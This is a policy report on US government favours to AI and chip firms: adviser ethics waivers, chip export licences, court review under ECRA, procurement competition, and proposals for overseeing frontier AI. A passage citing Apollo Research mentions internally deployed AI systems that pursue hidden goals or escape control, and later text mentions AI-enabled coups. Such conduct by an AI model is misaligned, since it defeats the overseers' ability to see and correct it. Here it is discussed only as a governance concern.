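**Whistleblowers** can explain why a decision looks odd in the records. Federal law protects employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority, but the protection depends on whom they tell. Employees may lose that protection if they give a journalist information that a statute makes confidential, but they can take the same information to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation. Unnamed insiders gave journalists much of the story of the Megaspeed inquiry and so helped start the investigations in Congress, though some of them may have taken a legal risk.

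### Part-time advisers with technology investments

Federal law makes it a crime for officials in the executive branch to take part in decisions that affect their own investments. The official who appointed them may waive the ban after finding that the investments are too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Such a finding can be misleading if it is based only on the share of an official's wealth at stake, since an adviser worth $1 billion with 1% of it in one company has $10 million at stake.

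For example, the venture capitalist David Sacks advised Trump part-time on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 as a "special government employee". This status is for people who work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. It let Sacks remain a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and be paid by it.

The White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and one for AI in June, according to Aggregoctt's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI.

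Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at substantial cost to himself. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

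The sales support his defence, but they don't address the criticism of what he kept. The approval carries less weight because Trump dismissed the ethics office's director a month before the first waiver, a sequence The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* points out.

The March waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning decisions about a whole industry. Under it, an adviser could help write a rule for every cryptocurrency company, but could not help one of them win a contract. This limit protects less in AI than it seems to, because a general rule may suit only a few firms, as the January 2026 chip rule does.

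Outsiders also could not check how many days Sacks worked. In a September 2025 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), Warren and seven other legislators calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did the job. Either explanation could be true, but neither Craft nor the White House published the total. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of Sacks, says advisers keep their own count and no mechanism removes those who exceed the limit.

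Sacks said in March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters, and he became co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. An ethics investigator should therefore keep checking advisers after they change posts. Members of an advisory committee can get a waiver under a different test, based on whether the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict. The documents to request are each waiver, the financial disclosures, a log of days worked, and a list of the adviser's recusals.

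### A one-page disclosure record

An agency could publish a short record for each privilege, and a researcher can compile one where the agency does not. It needs eight fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Legal names of the company, its parent and the final user |
| Legal basis | The statute, rule, contract or order that allows the privilege |
| Criteria | The tests the beneficiary passed, and how many others applied |
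| Term | Start and end dates, and who can renew or revoke it |
| Value | Money, chips or time, with approved and delivered amounts on separate lines |
| Conditions | What the beneficiary must do, and who checks |
| Official contacts | Meetings, calls and gifts, with names and dates |
| Reviewer | Who examined the decision, and who can reopen it |

Each entry should have a date and a source. If nobody outside the government knows the answer, the entry should read "unknown" and name the office most likely to have it.

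The table below fills in the record for the chip licences that the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed. Its entries come from the committee's release, reports about it, and the rules and testimony described earlier.

| Field | Known by early December 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Nvidia and AMD as sellers. Approved buyers include Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000) | Who would use chips sold through intermediaries |
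| Legal basis | ECRA, the EAR and the January 2026 review policy | Whether BIS approved any licence before that policy took effect |
| Criteria | The policy's tests. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low" | Why BIS approved some requests and not others |
| Term | BIS licences ordinarily last four years | Whether these have a shorter term |
| Value | 879,868 chips approved. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in one quarter from H200 and related sales in China | How many chips each buyer received |
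| Conditions | Customer checks, American laboratory tests and a cap on volume | Whether anyone must inspect the chips in China |
| Official contacts | Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, and Kessler led the work on the H200 terms | A full list of contacts, including AMD's |
| Reviewer | BIS says that several agencies take part in decisions | Which agencies objected, if any |

Separate lines for approvals and deliveries would have prevented approved chips from being described as delivered. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's military list, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The four buyers named in the table account for 272,000, or 31%, of the chips approved for sale. But BIS marked the approved licences "not shipped" in May, and Nvidia shipped relatively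 few H200s before it stopped.

Inquisitr cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. An investigator should ask what officials knew about those buyers when they cleared the licences, because the later listing does not show that BIS ignored a warning.

The number of chips requested can also mislead. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, took BIS's approval of about one requested chip in four as a sign that the agency was being selective. That may be right, but companies can ask for more than they expect to get, and some requests may still have been pending in May. A single Nvidia application sought 445,000 H200s for Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

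The intermediaries are the most worrying gap. Mast said Nvidia's applications named two fake companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspected of being smuggling fronts. New York Times reporters had found their offices empty. The news site Forkast cites a July Reuters report that Maginfra had received clearance for H200s. An auditor should compare that approval with whatever BIS knew about Maginfra at the time.

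### Protecting security and trade secrets

A licence application can reveal a customer's name, the price it pays, the size of its order and the location of its data centre. Competitors could use these details to win the customer, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to find weak points in the controls. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected their answers to be published. When Congress wrote the older law, a Senate committee also wanted to protect information that private parties submit, according to an appeals court ruling on Justia.

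The November release gives only weak evidence of how much disclosure costs a company. AMD's shares fell 7.7% that day and Nvidia's 3.3%, but the Nasdaq index also fell 2.2%, and Nvidia was already in the middle of a scandal.

#### Delayed publication

Delayed publication works for secrets that lose their value with time. If the Commerce Department had published the Annex A list of Mythos users a few months after lifting the restrictions, the names would have done little to help hackers find who had special access to the model. But a company left off the list would have learned the names too late to object. The chip figures also came too late, because the public saw them only after Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s.

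Congress could get notice earlier than the public. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes Mast's AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of advanced chip sales to adversaries, as it does for large arms sales. Legislators would then have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking a licence, a delay that would burden exporters. The bill passed Mast's committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and senators included it in a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill.

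#### Aggregated figures

Publishing only totals protects individual customers but hides who benefited. Someone who saw only the total of 879,868 would not know that 17% of the approved chips were for Tencent.

Totals may also fail to keep each seller's figures confidential. Suppose BIS reports that it allowed two companies to export a total of 100,000 chips. A company that was allowed 80,000 can work out that its rival was allowed 20,000. BIS could publish a range instead, such as 75,000 to 125,000, but then an auditor could not tell whether the companies had stayed within a limit of 100,000.

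#### Closed sessions

A committee meeting in private can see names, prices and intelligence together, but it loses the help of outsiders, who may know things that are not in the file. Staff who read only the applications for chips going through Maginfra would have seen a "low" risk of diversion. It was reporters who raised the alarm, after visiting the company's office. A committee could partly make up for that loss by hiring experts with security clearances or asking the GAO to check a sample of buyers.

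Closed sessions also depend on members who want to ask hard questions. If both parties' leaders on the committee support the favoured company, the committee may not read its file.

An agency can release the disclosure record in stages. It could usually publish the legal basis, criteria, term and reviewer immediately, and give the names, quantities and conditions to a committee on the same day. It could publish those details after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless an official explained in writing to the committee why publishing a particular item would still be dangerous. Some abuses would still come to light too late to stop, but officials would know from the start that the names would probably become public.

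## How to set conditions, allow appeals and keep awards competitive

Disclosure lets people see a privilege but leaves it in place. To change the privilege, a government can improve how officials decide who gets it, make companies compete for it, attach conditions to it or pass a new law. The right choice depends on what went wrong. If officials picked a friend's company when ten others were qualified, an open competition would help. If only one company can do the work, the conditions matter more.

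### Fair procedure

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials can choose whom they like | Adversaries learn something about what worries officials | Federation of American Scientists, Mayer Brown |
| Written reasons | Nobody can tell why rivals got different treatment | Staff time, and the work of removing secrets | Just Security |
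| Deadlines and expiry dates | A delay works as a refusal, or a temporary favour becomes permanent | Rushed reviews, and less certainty for investors | De Mooy |
| Appeal | A mistake stands | More delay, and a second team of informed officials | RUSI |

Criteria and reasons for decisions work best together. A company rejected under a rule that asks for "strong security" cannot tell what it lacks unless officials give a reason, such as that its staff share passwords. It can then fix the problem and apply again. Similarly, Just Security urged the Commerce Department in June 2026 to publish guidance on the threat behind its order to Anthropic, the steps that would remove the threat, and the likelihood that other models shared it.

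A deadline needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval is risky for chips, because the government can't easily get them back from a foreign buyer. Automatic refusal lets an official block a company by doing nothing. For chips, an overdue decision could go to a named senior official, with a notice to Congress. Automatic approval makes more sense for access to a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off that access later.

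Expiry dates stop a favour from continuing after the reason for it has gone, but they also give officials more chances to put pressure on companies. A company with a one-year licence has to ask for renewal four times as often as a company with a four-year licence. Officials could reduce this pressure by renewing automatically unless they find, in writing, that the company broke a condition or that the security risk has changed.

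Foreign customers need clear rules too, because an order to an American developer can cut them off. When the European Commission presented its technology plans in June 2026, executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, accepts that Washington cannot promise allies permanent access to American AI, but argues that it can set clear rules for cutting off access and eventually write those rules into law. Such rules would leave the government less free to act without warning.

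### What a court can review under ECRA

ECRA's exclusion from the Administrative Procedure Act comes from one sentence in the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4821*. For decisions under ECRA, it switches off most of the act, including:

- the duty to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect
- the rules for formal hearings
- the right to ask a judge to cancel a decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

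The exclusion has an exception for civil penalties, so BIS must offer an exporter a hearing before fining it. But a company that loses business because BIS licensed its rival gets no hearing.

Two kinds of claim can still reach a court. In one, the company argues that officials did something the statute gave them no power to do. These claims rarely succeed. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that they work only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and breaks a specific prohibition. In the D.C. Circuit case *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), for example, BIS had put a spinning company in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied. The company asked for an emergency order on the ground that BIS had exceeded its powers, and lost in both the trial court and the appeals court.

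The other kind of claim relies on the Constitution. A company can argue that officials punished it for its speech or took away its rights without fair process. Anthropic persuaded one court that the Pentagon had retaliated against it, although that case involved a different law and unusually good evidence of motive. Harvard Law Review notes a related argument in the Legion lawsuit, that Fable's answers are "informational materials", a category that sanctions law protects to preserve free access to information.

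Neither claim helps a rival much. If BIS licenses Nvidia in a month and leaves a smaller chip designer waiting for a year, both actions probably fall within its powers, and the smaller company would need evidence of an unconstitutional motive.

The Chinese drone maker DJI was listed under a law without this exclusion, so judges could examine the Pentagon's reasoning, even though the security concerns were similar to those behind the Entity List. DJI challenged its listing as a Chinese military company, arguing that the decision lacked evidence, an adequate explanation and due process. In an August 2026 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Garcia (2026) upheld part of the lower court's ruling against DJI, reversed part and sent the case back.

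Legal scholars differ on how much courts will scrutinise national-security decisions. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) concludes that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. The Georgetown law professor Donohue (2026) finds that judges have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. Both can be right, because Donohue's trend mostly concerns decisions reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, which required judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, also rests on a section of that act from which ECRA exempts export decisions. Export decisions may therefore stay largely protected until Congress changes section 4821.

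Moloney (2025) criticises Entity List decisions for their secrecy, long delays and limited court review. The 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic gives a company 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order, and lets the judges read classified evidence in private. Congress could allow the same review for is-informed letters and keep each letter in force while the court decides, so that a suspect buyer could not use a lawsuit to stock up. This would give a targeted company a real appeal. For rivals to benefit, Congress would also have to let them challenge decisions that favour a competitor.

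BIS's existing appeal process is weak. An affected company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, currently Jeffrey Kessler. Kessler also led the negotiations over Nvidia's H200 terms. To grant an appeal against the June letter, if the rules allow one, he would have had to overrule his boss, Howard Lutnick. An official from another department would be more independent, but might know less about export controls.

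In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests another protection. Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to use AI at least as capable as the AI officials use against them. A small exporter could then check a long technical refusal without hiring a large law firm. The right would be hard to provide if the government used a secret model or one still in its preview period.

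### The EU's published powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and these powers are due to apply from August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and other information it needs to check whether a company is following the law. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

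| | June 2026 letter to Anthropic | EU request under Article 91 or 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive one | A company that BIS or the Commerce Secretary selects | Any supplier of a general-purpose model |
| What officials must set out | The letter cited two legal provisions but did not specify which aspect of the models it controlled | The legal basis, the purpose, what the company must provide, the deadline and the possible fine |
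| Immediate effect | Anthropic had 90 minutes to cut off foreign users | The company provides information or access, and the model stays on sale |
| Independent review | Very limited under ECRA | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine |

Articles 91 and 92 are for gathering information, so comparing them with the June letter favours the EU in one way. The letter is closer to Article 93, under which the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the order of these powers is useful, because it encourages officials to ask for documents and test a model before taking it off the market. Lutnick could have asked Anthropic for its safety tests on 12 June and restricted the models only if the answers were poor, though that might have taken too long in a true emergency.

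The EU rules also leave out much of what this kind of investigation covers. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) explains that Article 2(3) exempts military AI and national-security uses such as surveillance and intelligence, and that France led the countries that wanted to keep the EU out of national security. Each country's rules would therefore govern an exclusive defence contract or a place on a classified network.

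### Competition in federal purchases

Rivals have much stronger legal rights over government contracts than over export licences. US agencies must normally let any qualified company bid for a contract, and if they skip the competition for a large one, they usually have to publish a written justification. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has to decide within 100 days. If the protest arrives quickly enough, the agency must usually suspend the contract until the decision. Protests slow the government down, and a losing company may use one to delay the winner. But they also give the losing bidder an independent review while it still has a chance of winning the work.

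The White House budget office set the main rules for buying AI in an April 2025 memorandum, which also restricts training on agency data. The office told agencies to seek competition and avoid becoming locked in to one supplier. Their contracts should cover knowledge transfer, clear prices and portability, which is the ability to move an agency's data and models to another system. A second memorandum, issued in December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

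Vague conditions, such as the neutrality terms, can weaken competition. Two honest reviewers could test the same model and disagree about whether it is neutral, so an official could penalise one supplier and excuse another. A published set of test questions, with the same pass mark for every supplier, would make such unequal treatment harder.

The Pentagon followed the spirit of the rules on competition when it signed agreements with four AI developers in July 2025, because it could then replace any one of them. Agencies can also stay outside the rules in several ways:

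- Besides national security systems, the April memorandum leaves out common products that contain AI, such as word processors.
- An agency can use an "other transaction". The GAO generally won't hear a protest about who won one, only about whether the agency was allowed to use it.
- A federal purchase below $15,000 usually needs no competing quotes, so the $1 subscriptions easily qualify.

Most of these routes have good uses. A laboratory that wants to try an experimental tool for a month should not have to run a six-month tender. The problem comes when the tool becomes the agency's main system without a competition. A contract signed before anyone starts using the tool can prevent that by setting a date for an open tender.

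Keeping a second supplier ready may cost less than the extra charges it prevents. In the earlier example of a classified network, an agency that would have to pay $26 million to switch suppliers could face up to $26 million in extra charges over five years. Suppose that testing and connecting a rival's model would cost $1 million a year and make switching almost free. The agency would then spend $5 million to avoid up to $26 million in charges, which is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that the first supplier would charge the full amount.

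Where the government can choose only one company, it can still limit that company's exclusive rights. For example, a laboratory agreement could give a company sole rights to use a battery dataset in cars for a year and let others use the same data for power grids. A company may pay or contribute less for narrower rights, so officials should compare that loss with the value of giving others access.

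### Resources in exchange for visibility

A government may also want to know what a company does with models it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, studies "internal deployment", in which a developer makes an AI system available only inside its organisation. It warns that a company could use such a system to speed up its own research and gain power unnoticed, or lose control of a system that pursues hidden goals. The subject has since become more urgent. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

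Stix and colleagues suggest that companies tell the government about their internal systems in return for access to energy and better security. Before using a system internally, a company would prepare a document describing the system's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards. The relevant agencies and selected staff with security clearances would see the document. Unlike the other remedies, this proposal addresses the problem that officials cannot oversee a system they do not know exists.

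Suppose the Energy Department offers a developer a power connection two years earlier than it could get one elsewhere. In return, whenever the developer starts using a new model to write code or run experiments, it must report this within seven days. The contract should define "use" carefully. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use, but a company's lawyers could read it more narrowly.

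#### Repayment and audits

The government needs a way to find out whether the reports are true, and a penalty if they are not. An audit right lets inspectors see usage logs, interview staff and compare what they find with the reports. A repayment clause makes the company return the value of the benefit if it breaks the agreement. The two work together. If a company would gain $50 million by hiding a system and has a 25% chance of being caught, hiding it pays unless the repayment exceeds:

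$50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million

If better audits raise the chance to 50%, a repayment of just over $100 million is enough. Inspectors cost money and could leak trade secrets, but a company might accept more audits in return for a smaller penalty.

A repayment clause does little if officials can waive it, as they did with Intel's earlier grants. A law could require officials to tell Congress 30 days before they waive a repayment. Shares in the company are a poor substitute, because their value rises with the company's profits whether or not it keeps its promises.

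#### When the bargain deepens dependence

The agreement can make it harder for each side to challenge the other. Once a developer has built a 500-megawatt data centre on federal land, officials can threaten its power supply to win an unrelated dispute. If the same data centre also runs the Pentagon's models, officials may ignore a false report from the company because they depend on the site too much to switch it off. The agreement should therefore list the breaches that can end it, give the company time to correct minor ones, and let the government impose penalties less severe than closing the site.

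The companies with the most to hide may refuse government support that requires disclosure. A developer with its own gas turbines and security guards can turn down federal help and keep its internal systems private. If the information is necessary for public safety, it is better to require it by law, whether or not a company takes government support. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Conditions on support are better suited to extra information that the government wants but does not need from every company.

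Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes giving developers access to large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Few developers could refuse, so the plan would reach even companies that would turn down cheap electricity to avoid oversight. But it would also let officials withhold chips from a critic. Clear conditions and an independent appeal become more important as a company's need for the benefit grows.

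### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. An independent evaluator would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials could block a model only over those risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

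OpenAI made a milder proposal eight days before Anthropic published its framework. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not stop a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). This would give officials less power to hurt a company they dislike, but also less power to stop a dangerous model.

Amodei extended his plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause and sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen describe the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one.

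The November plan would let the government block training as well as release. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that two of the principles together come close to a licence to train. Such a licence could become the most valuable state privilege in the industry, so protections against favouritism would be very important. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. The June essay does not specify the protections, which could include a published standard, an evaluator whom the deciding official cannot dismiss, and a court that can read the test results.

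Congress would also need to specify whether the law replaces other powers. Under Amodei's June plan, an official who wanted to block Fable would have had to rely on an outside assessment of one of the four risks. But if Congress left ECRA unchanged, the same official could ignore the new process and send another is-informed letter.

#### Who would gain?

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. If testing costs $10 million a model, for example, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $2 billion model but triples the cost for a company that spends $5 million adapting an existing one.

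A high threshold answers much of this objection by exempting the smaller company. Belfield argues that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and that compliance would be a small part of their total costs. But Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers that thresholds for controlling the pace of development be based on a model's abilities. A cheap model could cross such a threshold, and the smaller company would then face the full cost of compliance. Exempting the company may be unsafe if its model can help someone build a weapon. The government could instead pay for the test or, if the company adapted another developer's model, let it rely on that developer's results for the parts it did not change.

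Amodei has an interest in the outcome because the rules would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public. An equal waiting period could help it stay ahead. If Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival and both must wait 60 days at the same stage, it is still four months ahead afterwards.

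Amodei stands to lose as well as gain, because a power to block the most capable models would often affect Anthropic first, as the June order did. But Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh. Amodei could fairly reply that a company that waits 90 days alone just falls behind its competitors. Sacks may have an interest too, because he kept technology investments while advising Trump.

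How a company promotes a law deserves as much attention as what the law says. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill written by Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked to see its published ideas as a bill, so it drafted one and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised both the bill's terms and the decision to circulate it. Companies often send draft laws to legislators, and their engineers may know details that committee staff do not. A committee could still use that knowledge, and reduce the company's advantage, by publishing any draft it uses with the author's name, so that rivals can respond before the definitions are settled.

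Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Democrats may be more receptive when they take over Congress in January, but the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### A public-private partnership

Belfield proposes a different plan, which would bring the most advanced AI development into a single project. A partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and companies, would train the largest models at highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot and, if that worked, grow and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or by one country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*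 (2025) also considers a centralised project, in a context where private companies develop AI with very little government oversight.

The partnership would end the race between its members and remove much of the pressure to cut corners on safety. It would also end the competition that protects the government. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI. If there were only one project, the Pentagon would have no other supplier, and companies outside the project might be unable to get enough chips. The report on AI-enabled coups describes this kind of exclusive access as one of the dangers.

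Congress and the courts would therefore have to provide some of the checks that competition provides now. Congress could fund the project for two years at a time and employ its own technical experts with full access. A court could approve sensitive uses, such as analysing Americans' private data. The United States already has a secret court for foreign-intelligence surveillance, but it usually hears only the government's side. A court for the partnership would therefore need an independent lawyer to argue against each request. Amodei worries that very capable AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A partnership between the two would need checks that neither its officials nor its member companies control.

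The partnership puts more power in one place than Amodei's plan does and depends more on Congress using its powers. Sacks's preference for fewer rules leaves more companies free to compete but protects the public less if one of them builds something dangerous. The partnership is the hardest of these plans to undo, which is a good reason to start with a small pilot and leave other companies free to continue.

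### Designing a 60-day preview for five firms

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is much better at finding software flaws than any model on sale. It agrees with the government that five firms may use the model for 60 days before everyone else. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, and 60 days is 1.97 months, the five firms get a model that can do tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(1.97/3.6) ≈ 1.5

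Keeping the list short reduces the security risk. If each firm has a 1% chance of leaking access during the preview, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five firms and 22% with 25. The safeguards therefore have to make a short list fair, rather than open the preview to everyone.

The government could run the preview on this timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
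| Twice a year, before any particular model | Officials publish the criteria, and firms apply to join a pool of approved candidates |
| 10 days before access | A panel ranks the candidates, and its members declare investments in them and contacts with them |
| Day 1 | Five firms start, rejected firms get written reasons, and a congressional committee gets the names and scores |
| Day 10 | An official who took no part in the selection finishes deciding appeals |
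| Day 30 | Auditors check the usage logs |
| Day 60 | The preview ends |
| Day 90 | The government publishes the names, the scores and the number of flaws fixed |

Approving candidates in advance allows a fair selection without delaying urgent repairs. It also keeps the existence of a new model secret until the panel meets. The panel could give half its points for the number of people outside each candidate firm who depend on the systems the firm would repair. A small company that maintains free encryption software for thousands of websites might then beat a bank with eight million customers.

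Appeals have to be quick, because a firm that wins one on day 50 gains almost nothing. The government could reserve two extra places for successful appeals, so that nobody already using the model has to leave. If both were filled, seven firms would have access and the chance of a leak would rise to about 7%.

The five firms would pay the same published price and could use the model only to find and fix flaws, not to build products, attract customers or trade shares. A firm that found a flaw in software used by others would have to tell the software's maintainer within seven days, so that its rivals' systems also became safer. If the auditors found a serious breach on day 30, the firm would lose its place to the next candidate and pay back the value of its early access.

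On day 60 the developer could offer the model to everyone. To delay that, the government would have to name the law that allowed the delay and send its reasons to the committee. It could extend the preview once, for 30 days, and would have to admit more firms from the pool if it did.
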